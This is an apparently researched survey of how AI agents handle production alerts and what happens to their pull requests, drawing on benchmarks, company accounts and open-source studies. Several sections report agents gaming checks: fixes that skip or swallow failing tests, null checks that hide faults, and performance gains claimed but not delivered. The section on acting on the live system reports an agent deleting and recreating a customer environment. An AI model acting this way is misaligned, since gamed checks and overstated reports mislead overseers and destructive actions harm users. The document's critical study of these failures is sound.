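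Claude Code came close to repairing the fault in one published case. It identified the service affected by a bad version label, but its first two configuration changes did nothing and the benchmark's safety rules blocked its next attempt. It started the correct rollback at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. In a real outage, the fault would have remained, so the rollback would have been late but still useful.

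Tian and colleagues tested ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, under less pressure. They gave it five or ten faults per run, and the faults stayed in place until the run ended.

| ReAct with Kimi K2.5 | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |

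With the same model and agent design, the share of faults repaired was 0.6% in the full runs and 50% in the short runs. Pressure therefore seems to explain most of the failure to repair faults in the full runs, though it had little effect on how well ReAct grouped alerts. However, the short runs also differed in their hardware, fault schedules and intervals between turns, and the comparison does not separate the effect of a deadline from that of having many faults at once.

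With five faults, ReAct repaired half but located only a fifth, so it repaired at least 30% without correctly naming the cause. Some of its diagnoses may have been correct but marked wrong, because the grading software accepts only exact matches with a list of names. The result still fits SREGym's finding that agents can often restore a system without diagnosing it correctly.

Lack of ability explains much of the remaining failure. ReAct left half of the faults unrepaired even when there were only five and none expired. With ten, it acted on the right service but did not repair it for 56% of faults. In the full runs, 44 of its 46 actions were on faults it never repaired. A few of those actions may have been correct but late, as Claude Code's rollback was, but Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reached the right service and applied the wrong remedy.

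Some of that weakness is due to the models. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive ones because on-call teams handle many alerts, and neither was among the most capable available. Kimi K2.5 was also the weakest model on SREGym. A model such as GPT-6 Astra would probably choose better remedies, but its perfect score on SREGym-Lite came from single incidents, and it would also have to finish each repair within minutes. Running it on the same 60 faults with and without the deadlines would show how much of the problem is speed.

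## Responding to an alert: what companies report

Some companies already let agents respond to real alerts, and several have described how. Their accounts are weaker evidence than benchmark results, because the team that built the system usually picks the examples and tallies the results, and most of the companies also sell the agent. The accounts are more useful for showing how much each company lets an agent do.

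In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), co-host Darin Pope describes a ladder of permissions. On the lowest rung, software only alerts a person. On the next, it restarts or rolls back a service when it recognizes a known pattern. Higher up, an agent investigates and reports a probable cause, and above that it also proposes a code fix for a person to approve. At the top, it fixes the fault and releases the fix alone. Pope doubts this will be possible in the next few years. A higher rung isn't always riskier than a lower one, because a rollback changes the live system at once, while a proposed fix changes nothing until someone merges it.

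### Investigating only

The Kiro team at Amazon sells a coding agent and also uses it to investigate alerts from the servers behind the product. The agent has read-only credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS). *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when one model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and replied with a one-sentence decision.

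The agent had narrowed the cause of the stalled responses to either a production bug or capacity scaling, and the engineer had to decide which to pursue.

An investigation the week before uncovered a hidden bug in another system that Kiro depends on. The alarm had looked like a capacity problem affecting a whole model, but the agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. An engineer could have done the same work, but Somarouthu argues that they could not have done it on a weekend night during an incident.

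The agent starts each session with an index of 107 playbooks, which are written instructions for particular situations, and opens the one that matches the alert. When a decision is ambiguous, it queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, but this does not measure how often the agent is right. The time of 13 minutes and 35 seconds comes from a single incident. The team has also recorded hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs, but these do not give an error rate because the corrections leave out any mistake that nobody noticed.

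RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, uses Devin Oncall in a similar way. According to Rachleff and colleagues, whose company sells the product, Devin collects and analyzes vehicle logs, and engineers review the analysis. One team was able to move several engineers back to product work.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic on keeping Claude running, gave a more mixed account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026. He now turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but he said that Claude does not fix incidents and pointed out that Anthropic was still hiring engineers for his team.

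Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 started failing, and he asked Claude to investigate. It traced the errors to the code that processes images, then read some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email pattern, most of which had not yet sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said that without Claude, he would have reported a bug to another team and never called in the people who deal with account abuse.

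Claude does worse when it has to explain what the evidence means. While it writes a reply, the servers cache their work on the conversation so far so they don't have to reprocess it for each new piece of text. If the cache breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess many prompts. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear. Claude repeatedly concludes that demand has risen and recommends adding servers, when the team should be repairing the cache.

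Palcuie had corrected this mistake six or seven times. He could write the right answer into Claude's standing instructions, but he expected Claude to make similar mistakes in other situations. He also warned that a new colleague would readily believe the explanation.

This is one engineer's experience, and models have improved since. But Palcuie works for the company that sells Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Rachleff and colleagues were still guarding against the same problem in October 2026. Devin Oncall's second agent looks for cases where the first mistook a correlation for a cause or dismissed contradictory data. For example, a recent release is only a lead until the agent has evidence that it caused the failure.

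### Proposing a mitigation

Another Anthropic team is more enthusiastic. In *Claude on call*, Sachin Malhotra describes using Claude as the first responder to failures in the company's CI system. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables or disables code without a new release. It also found that turning the flag off would be safe. Malhotra asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

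Claude's median time to a first analysis is 14 minutes, and its quickest first reports have named the cause within four minutes. Anthropic produced these figures itself in an article promoting Claude Tag, the product the team uses. Malhotra acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get the cause right the first time, but gives no success rate.

The two Anthropic accounts are easier to reconcile when a mitigation is easy to undo. If turning off the flag had not helped, someone could have turned it back on. Similarly, if Claude suggests a rollback and rollbacks are easy, Palcuie recommends doing it and checking whether the errors fall, which tests the diagnosis. This works less well when the proposed action takes a lot of resources or time.

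Palcuie also worries that engineers who only approve Claude's suggestions may learn little from easy incidents and be unprepared for a serious one that Claude can't solve.

### From alert to pull request

LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (September 2026) describes three agents that work from an alert to a pull request. Ari Salem, the engineer who built the system, wrote the account. LaunchDarkly sells feature flags and tools for controlling AI agents.

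The first agent investigates the alert and posts a summary. If it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real and needs action, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. A second agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and can either rewrite the plan, or reject it and call in a person. If it approves the plan, a third agent makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it, so the human decision comes after the code is written.

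Nawaz Dhandala, whose company OneUptime sells incident-management software, told DevOps Paradox that he would now put an agent on call under a similar arrangement, which he would not have done six months earlier. The agent would investigate while the engineer slept, then wake the engineer to review and merge a finished fix.

### How often engineers accept automatic repairs

Meta and Google have published figures on what happens to repairs like these. Both companies tested internal tools, using models from 2025 or earlier, and measured the results themselves. The bugs came from bug reports and failing tests rather than live outages.

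At Google, early results depended heavily on whether a person or an automated checker had reported the bug. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs that engineers had already fixed with patches of under 150 lines. Automated checkers had reported 100 of these bugs, and people the other 78. The table shows how often at least one attempt passed the tests, and how often at least one was equivalent to the engineers' fix.

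| Type of bug | Number | Passed the tests | Matched the engineers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors and similar faults | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Tests that work only in a certain order | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| All machine-reported bugs | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| Human-reported bugs | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The large drop in the second row occurred because the researchers checked each repair with only one order of the tests, so an agent could make the tests pass in that order without fixing the underlying problem.

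Machine reports usually explain how to reproduce the failure, and the agent often began by reproducing it. With human reports, it usually had to search for the relevant code first. In runs that never produced a passing patch, the agent edited the right file 53.8% of the time for machine-reported bugs, but only 3.5% of the time for human-reported ones. The human-reported bugs also needed more complex fixes, so better reports might close only part of the gap.

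The same difference probably applies to alerts. An alert with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when a program failed, resembles a machine-reported bug. An alert that shows only a rising error rate gives the agent much less information.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 174 human-reported bugs. A single attempt succeeded 11% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeded for 27% of the bugs. The 27% is close to the 25.6% in the earlier study, although the bugs were different.

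*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports how often Meta's engineers merged an agent's repairs. The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, runs when a test fails in code that engineers have already merged. It submits a patch only if the broken test now passes, a language model approves the patch and CI finds no problems. From February to April 2025, it submitted 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which was 25.5% of those submitted and 31.5% of those reviewed. These figures leave out failures for which the agent submitted no patch, so it must have repaired a smaller share of all the failures it attempted.

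Many of the unmerged patches may not have been wrong. Maddila and colleagues analyzed a non-random sample of 100 comments from engineers. Of these, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed unpredictably. Another 19 described partly correct patches that were still useful, often as a starting point. Eleven concerned changes that made sense for the test but not for the live system, such as removing a setting that a program was using.

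Google's later figures come from an agent that responds at an earlier stage, when a developer's change fails tests before merging. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports results since October 2025. The agent uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code, so the model is older than the publication date suggests.

| Stage | Changes | Share of previous stage |
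|---|---|---|
| Agent attempted a fix | 781,874 | |
| Agent obtained a fix | 421,818 | 54.0% |
| Agent posted the fix | 295,508 | 70.1% |
| Developer previewed the fix | 65,069 | 22.0% |
| Developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 43.9% |

Developers applied only 9.7% of the posted fixes. Before the launch, however, three experienced developers had judged the agent's fix correct for 131 of 195 failures (67%), so poor quality can't be the only reason developers applied so few.

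Most developers never opened the suggestion, partly because of timing. The agent took a median of just under ten minutes to produce a fix, while a quarter of developers had edited their change within seven minutes of a failure. Others looked at a correct fix and typed it in themselves. One developer saw the agent's answer only after debugging the problem by hand, and confirmed that it was right.

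The acceptance rates at Meta and Google are not directly comparable because Meta sent its patches to engineers for formal review, whereas Google's developers could ignore a suggestion without replying. Neither rate is a simple measure of how many patches were correct.

### Fixes that hide the symptom

Some of the rejected fixes at Google made the tests pass without repairing anything. Ziftci and colleagues show one that made the system skip the failing test and another that caught the test's error and discarded it. The agent also sometimes suggested undoing the developer's change. It did these things despite clear instructions not to, and the team is adding a check for them.

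A null check can hide a fault in a live system in the same way. Null marks a missing value, and a program that tries to use it as real data often crashes. On DevOps Paradox, Pope gives the example of an agent that responds to such a crash by adding a null check without investigating why the value was missing.

Suppose an online shop's program crashes when it tries to print a delivery label for an order without an address. An agent might add the two lines that start with `if` and `return`:

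```python
def print_label(order):
    if order.address is None:
        return
    printer.send(format_label(order.address))
```

A repair that only prevents the crashes also stops the alert. But if a fault in the checkout is losing customers' addresses, their parcels still have no labels, and now nobody gets a warning. A proper repair would involve tracing the missing addresses to the checkout and fixing the fault there. Either repair would pass a test that only checked whether the program still crashed.

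Sometimes a null check is the right fix. For example, an order may have no address because the customer will collect it from the shop. The two-line fix for the Django login bug in SWE-bench was also a check for missing values. A null check is correct only if the value is allowed to be missing, and that may not be clear from the line that crashes.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. One engineer at Meta thought the agent was "being dumb" when it disabled part of a test, then realized that the patch was right. While dealing with an incident, a colleague had disabled the code that this part of the test checked.

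Cambronero and colleagues measured how well Google's agent repaired crashes caused by null values, using 198 machine-reported cases from live use. The code's owners or the researchers judged the patches. About 38% of the patches that passed the build and regression tests were acceptable, rising to 62% after a strict filter discarded weaker patches. These figures don't show how many of the unacceptable patches merely hid the symptom, because some may have been wrong in other ways.

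### Acting on the live system

Some customers let Devin Oncall act before a person has reviewed its work. According to Rachleff and colleagues, it often resolves medium-severity problems at the software company Reducto, or opens and tests a pull request before paging an engineer. At AngelList, a platform for startup investing, it reportedly handled half of all incidents entirely on its own. It also identified the correct cause 3.5 times as often as AngelList's in-house tool, Sky.

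Cognition makes these claims in its product announcement, which doesn't give the number of incidents or define handling one "end-to-end". Handling half of all incidents would be impressive if Devin had repaired serious faults, but much less so if many were false alarms that needed only an explanation. The comparison with Sky also depends on how often Sky was right. If both tools faced the same incidents, Sky was right at most 29% of the time, since 3.5 times that is about 100%. If Sky was right 10% of the time, Devin was right only 35% of the time.

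Anthropic's CI team allows a narrower kind of action. Anthropic describes a separate agent that releases new code gradually behind a feature flag, watches for problems, and automatically increases or reduces the code's use.

An outage at AWS in December 2025 shows the danger of giving an agent too much access, though Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro change a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

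Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

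A similar dispute followed in March 2026, over outages at Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The March report is weaker evidence than the December report, which describes a specific action by an agent.

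The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. Engineers could have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro could then have chosen a destructive action. The Kiro team's on-call agent has read-only credentials, so if it tried to delete a customer system, AWS would reject the command.

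## What happens to agents' pull requests in open-source projects

Open-source projects leave a fuller record of agents' work than companies such as Google and Meta, which choose what to publish. Anyone can read the projects' pull requests on GitHub, including those that maintainers rejected. Most studies of how agents perform in these projects use a public dataset called AIDev.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset release with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. The agents Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code produced them before August 2025. Only 2,807 of the projects have more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users and a rough measure of popularity. Researchers usually study the 33,596 pull requests from those projects, for which the dataset also includes review comments and the changed lines. The first release, described in *The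 Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests, and a version that runs to October 2025 has 2.7 million.

According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies an agent's pull request by the account that opened it, labels the product adds, or details in the commits. A pull request written with an agent counts as human if it has none of these traces, so some of the "human" pull requests in the comparisons below were probably written with an agent's help.

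### Merge rates by task and agent

Ehsani and colleagues analyzed 33,596 pull requests by agents, of which projects had merged 71.5%. The merge rate was 84% for documentation, 79% for CI changes and 74% for build changes, but only 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones.

The differences between agents were even greater. The first four columns of figures in this table come from Ehsani and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the counts that *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) gives for the same bug fixes, and leaves out pull requests that were still open.

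| Agent (2025) | All tasks | Documentation | Performance | Bug fixes | Bug fixes, closed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 92% | 68% | 82% | 85% |
| Cursor | 65% | 74% | 46% | 68% | 77% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 75% | 67% | 57% | 73% |
| Devin | 54% | 71% | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Copilot | 43% | 61% | 27% | 42% | 54% |

Claude Code's 67% rate for performance comes from only three pull requests. Codex's rate for bug fixes was almost twice Copilot's, but several features of the data distort the comparison, so the gap alone doesn't show that Codex was by far the better agent.

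Documentation pull requests were merged more often than bug fixes partly because the agents did different mixes of work. Codex, which had the highest merge rates, made 66% of the documentation pull requests but 54% of the bug fixes, while Copilot made 12% of the documentation pull requests and 25% of the bug fixes. If every task had the same mix of agents as the whole dataset, the merge rate would be about 83% for documentation and 69% for bug fixes, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 14.

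Another problem is how to count pull requests that are still open. Copilot and Devin seem about equally successful at fixing bugs, with 42% and 43% of their fixes merged. But 22% of Copilot's fixes were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. Among fixes that had been either merged or rejected, Copilot's merge rate was ten points higher.

### Who checks the patch first

The agents also differ in who sees a patch before it becomes a pull request. A maintainer can assign an issue to Copilot, which writes the patch and opens the pull request itself, so its failed patches are public. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request usually comes from the account of the developer who ran the agent. That developer can read the patch first and discard it without opening a pull request.

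Two equally good agents can have different public merge rates if users discard more of one agent's bad patches before submitting the rest. Suppose each agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are good enough to merge. If the first agent's users discard 30 of the bad ones, its public merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the second agent's patches are all submitted, its rate is 60%.

The developer who ran the agent often also decides whether to merge its pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which six agents tried to make software faster. Among those that were merged, the person who opened the pull request also merged it 81% of the time for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. For Copilot and Devin, someone else merged it in every case where the record showed who did.

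For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually examined a sample of pull requests. Reviewers had asked for changes or added their own commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167. Codex users may have made corrections before submitting their pull requests, or may have made none, and the public record doesn't show which.

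Merge rates also vary by project, and a few projects that use an agent heavily can shift its average. Two projects supplied 121 of the 408 closed performance fixes by Codex in the data Qi and colleagues used. In their analysis, the best predictor of whether a project would merge a fix was the share of earlier agent pull requests it had merged. The merge rate ranged from 33% in projects that had merged few of those to 84% in projects that had merged nearly all.

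Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used a statistical model to allow for differences between projects. Their data cover 9,428 closed pull requests in 489 Python projects, up to November 20, 2025. Before the adjustment, projects had merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex and 76% of those from Claude Code. The model's estimates for a typical project reversed the order:

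| Agent | Estimated chance of merging |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84.3% |
| Codex | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 59.6% |
| Devin | 43.0% |

Much of Codex's work was evidently in projects that merge almost every pull request. The gap between Claude Code and Codex in the adjusted figures is not statistically significant, and Claude Code had only 219 pull requests. This kind of adjustment can't correct for patches that developers discarded in private, because those patches left no record. Devin came last or next to last in every comparison so far, so its low rate is harder to explain away, although private checking also raised its rate the least.

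### Why projects turned pull requests down

A pull request can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests across the five agents and gave each a main reason it wasn't merged. They could still open 562 of them.

| Main reason | Number | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with no meaningful human response | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
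| Failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

The last row includes wrong descriptions, license problems, pull requests that developers opened only to test their setup, and nine cases in which the agent kept failing to follow a reviewer's instructions.

Duplicates are common partly because agents make it easy to try the same job more than once. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev were open at the same time as another one from an agent. Most of these were presumably separate work, but when two solve the same problem, the project needs only one.

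Peralta and colleagues sorted 353 rejected pull requests into three groups. In 35.7%, they found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicate work or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. The researchers conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. Rejections do overstate errors, but 35.7% is a minimum, because a maintainer may close an obviously bad patch without comment. If every unexplained rejection were of that kind, agent failures would account for 69% of the rejections.

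Alam and colleagues looked only at bug fixes, which are closer to the small tasks that teams give agents. They read 326 fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason for closing one, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical faults account for about 39%, close to the minimum from Peralta and colleagues.

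One of the technical failures was a fix for Azure Cloud Shell, where mismatched versions of some Microsoft modules stopped them from loading. The agent kept committing changes in response to the reviewers, but the tests kept failing, and a maintainer eventually closed the pull request.

Some reasons applied mostly to one product. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 fixes that failed tests, and Devin for 27 of the 30 that closed through inactivity. Devin's figure is weak evidence of the quality of its code, because Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that ended with its standard message, "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days". No person had written anything in 26 of them.

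### How many were accepted as submitted

Merge rates also don't show how much work a pull request needed before it was merged. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, measured this for Claude Code in its first two months, from February 24 to April 30, 2025. They found its pull requests by searching for the line "Generated with Claude Code", which the agent adds to its descriptions. They compared 567 of them, from 157 projects, with 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without the agent.

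| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of merged pull requests that needed no revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged as submitted, out of all | 46% | 53% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

The third row is the product of the first two. Fewer than half of the agent's pull requests were merged exactly as submitted, but the human figure was only seven points higher. Pull requests that needed revising took about the same amount of extra work in both groups. Of the revisions to the agent's work, 47.7% included bug fixes and 29.0% included documentation changes.

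The comparison is fairer than most because both groups of pull requests came from the same developers and projects, but the tasks differed. Claude Code's pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones, and 40% of Claude Code's had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones. The measure of revision is also rough. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it contained a single commit when the project merged it, so they could not see any corrections the developer made before submitting it.

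The 83.8% merge rate is far above the 59% that Ehsani and colleagues found for the same product. Watanabe and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open and accepted projects with as few as ten stars. Their matching also excluded developers who had written no other pull requests for the project. The same agent can therefore have a merge rate of 59% or 84%, depending on which pull requests researchers count.

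Of the 92 pull requests from Claude Code that projects rejected, 59 had no explanation. Projects chose another solution over 11 of them, and five were meant only to trigger the automated checks. Watanabe and colleagues could attribute only four rejections to technical faults, and one to a developer who did not trust code written by Claude.

### Fixes that came after the merge

Once a project merges a change, fixing any faults in it becomes the project's responsibility. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined how many merged pull requests needed a follow-up fix, comparing 6,774 from agents, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, with 5,044 from humans. All came from projects with at least 500 stars.

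In the first step, a later pull request counted as a candidate if the same project merged it within 30 days, it was labeled as a fix, and it edited at least one of the same files. Files that change constantly, such as changelogs, did not count. This test is deliberately loose, so candidates may include unrelated edits to the same file and fixes for faults that existed before the agent's change.

The second step was to check whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had broken. Two of the researchers labeled 50 pairs and agreed on 45. They then used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to label the other 4,716 pairs. One of them checked a sample of the model's labels, and 54 of the 60 direct-fix labels in the sample were correct.

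The researchers could follow 4,505 agent merges for a full 30 days. Of these, 22.9% had a candidate, meaning a later fix to the same files, and 4.5% had a verified fix. Allowing for the model's mistakes lowers the verified rate to about 4.1%. Counting every later fix to the same files would therefore overstate the problem about fivefold.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people using only merges from the same period. Fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the human ones, a difference of about 13 per thousand merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, this means an agent's merge was about 1.6 times as likely to need one.

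Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The true rates must be higher for both groups, because the method misses faults that surface later, fixes made in a different file, and fixes that are part of a larger change. The comparison is valid only if the method misses these equally often for both groups. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of code quality from that of the kind of task, and agents may have been given tasks that were more likely to need a second attempt.

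Codex had the highest rate among the agents, at 5.5%, and also the highest merge rate. Lighter checking could explain both, but so could differences between the projects, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Within a project, a large number of commits in the original pull request was the clearest sign that it would need a fix. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, even when both changed the same number of files. Changes that took many attempts were apparently more likely to still contain mistakes.

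### Who wrote the fixes

Among the verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests, the original agent wrote 69.6%, people wrote 27.4%, and another agent or an automated account wrote 3.0%. Similarly, people wrote 89.1% of the fixes to human work. The original agent's share ranged from 59.2% for Codex to 95.0% for Copilot, excluding Claude Code, whose merges had only two verified fixes.

"The same agent" here means the same product, and the agent did not necessarily notice its own mistake. A user may have found the fault, reported it and asked the agent to fix it. The dataset would record only that the agent wrote the patch, not who found the problem or how long that took.

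Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, looked at explicit references between pull requests and found more evidence of agents repairing agents' work. In the project pdfme, for instance, an agent's pull request referenced the one before it while fixing a type conversion error. Of 88 references that agents made to earlier agent work, 68% were corrections, including fixes, reversals and the retirement of old code, compared with 41% in a sample of 125 references that people made.

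The paper's title suggests that agents do most of the correcting, but people made 1,922 of the 2,010 references. Even if well under half of those were corrections, they would far outnumber the agents' 60. More than half of the human references came from work that had an AI tool as co-author, so the two groups are not clearly separate.

### Faults that nobody had reported

A follow-up fix requires someone to notice the fault. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, instead searched for faults directly. They took 1,210 agent-written bug fixes merged into Python projects and ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the fix.

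About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Nearly 90% of the 1,190 issues were code smells, most often the same text repeated in several places or a function that had become too complicated. SonarQube classed only 48 as bugs, but it gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The most common bug was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which makes a Python program fail when it reaches that line.

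Cynthia and colleagues describe such issues as frequent, although 84% of the fixes introduced none. They had no human fixes for comparison, so their results don't show whether agents are worse than people. The differences between agents mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for the size of the changes.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did compare agents with people, using 2,275 merged pull requests from each group and tracing later bugs back to the commits that introduced them. The agents' work was about as likely as human work to have introduced a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. This contrasts with the result on follow-up fixes.

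The two studies measured different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes within a month and compared agents with people inside the same project, which removes a large source of error. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used only Python projects but had newer data. Neither result is strong enough to discount the other. Together they make it unlikely that agents' merged work was several times as faulty as human work in 2025, but they leave open whether it was somewhat worse.

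### Merged without working

Performance fixes are useful for checking whether merged changes work, because anyone can time the old and new versions. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged fixes, chosen from those that also changed a test. They ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes.

Of the 30 fixes, 18 made the program as much faster as the agent had claimed. Three made it faster, but by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered, which a pure speed improvement shouldn't do.

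In one case, Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, to make it reuse stored frequency data when zooming in instead of recalculating it. The project's owner merged the 19-line patch four minutes after opening the pull request, with no comments. The new code checks whether it has already stored the data for a recording, but it never saves the value it needs for that check, so the program still does the whole calculation every time for decoded audio. Nothing crashes and the picture is correct, so a user would have no reason to report a fault.

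Including test changes or measurements of the improvement made no visible difference to whether a project accepted a fix. Test changes appeared in 35% of merged fixes and 37% of rejected ones. Measurements appeared in 15% of merged fixes and 20% of rejected ones, but this difference was not significant when Qi and colleagues compared fixes from the same agent. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections.

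Maintainers may have been sensible to ignore the agents' measurements. Qi and colleagues also reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement, and only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement. This test was smaller than the one on merged fixes and used fewer runs, so comparing the two can't show that maintainers chose well.

A merge is good evidence that somebody with authority over the project wanted the change. Usually it also means that the automated checks passed, or that any failures didn't matter to that person. It is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, since many of the agents' pull requests have no recorded human review, and the person who merges one is often the person who asked for it. A rejection is no better evidence that the code is faulty, because a quarter of the unmerged pull requests in the sample from Ehsani and colleagues only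 duplicated other work.

This also explains why projects merged 71.5% of agents' pull requests, while the maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 40% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. METR's maintainers had to read every patch and could not ask for a second version. In real projects, a developer chooses which tasks to give the agent and which results to submit, and can have a patch revised until it is acceptable. METR's figure is therefore closer to measuring the agent's first attempt, while the merge rate is closer to measuring what a developer and an agent achieve together.

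### Agents released in 2026

The newest data in these studies, from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, end in November 2025, and the data on follow-up fixes cover only pull requests merged in July 2025 or earlier. Teams now use models that are several generations newer.

Better models should write fewer faulty patches, but merge rates may not rise to match. From May 2025 to October, when the data ended, the monthly merge rate for performance fixes ranged from 53% to 69%. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of using agents into four equal parts and found that the estimated chance of a pull request being merged stayed between 64% and 68%, with no significant change. Benchmark scores rose that year. Better code does not make duplicate or unanswered pull requests less common, and developers may respond to a better agent by giving it harder tasks.

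Follow-up fixes would be a better guide to progress, but researchers will need to know which model wrote each change. Li and colleagues list the agent for each pull request, but not the model it used.

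## How results change as the task grows towards the whole codebase

Agents do better on small changes than on large ones in most comparisons. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size, because large tasks also tend to be vaguer and benchmark builders often grade them more strictly.

### Change size and merging

Daniel Vaughan's *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (2026) reports that, among the pull requests Ehsani and colleagues studied, the rejected ones changed 17% more lines and 10% more files than the merged ones. This difference is modest. If a typical merged pull request changed 50 lines, a typical rejected one would change about 58, and nobody could predict a task's size that closely when deciding whether to give it to an agent.

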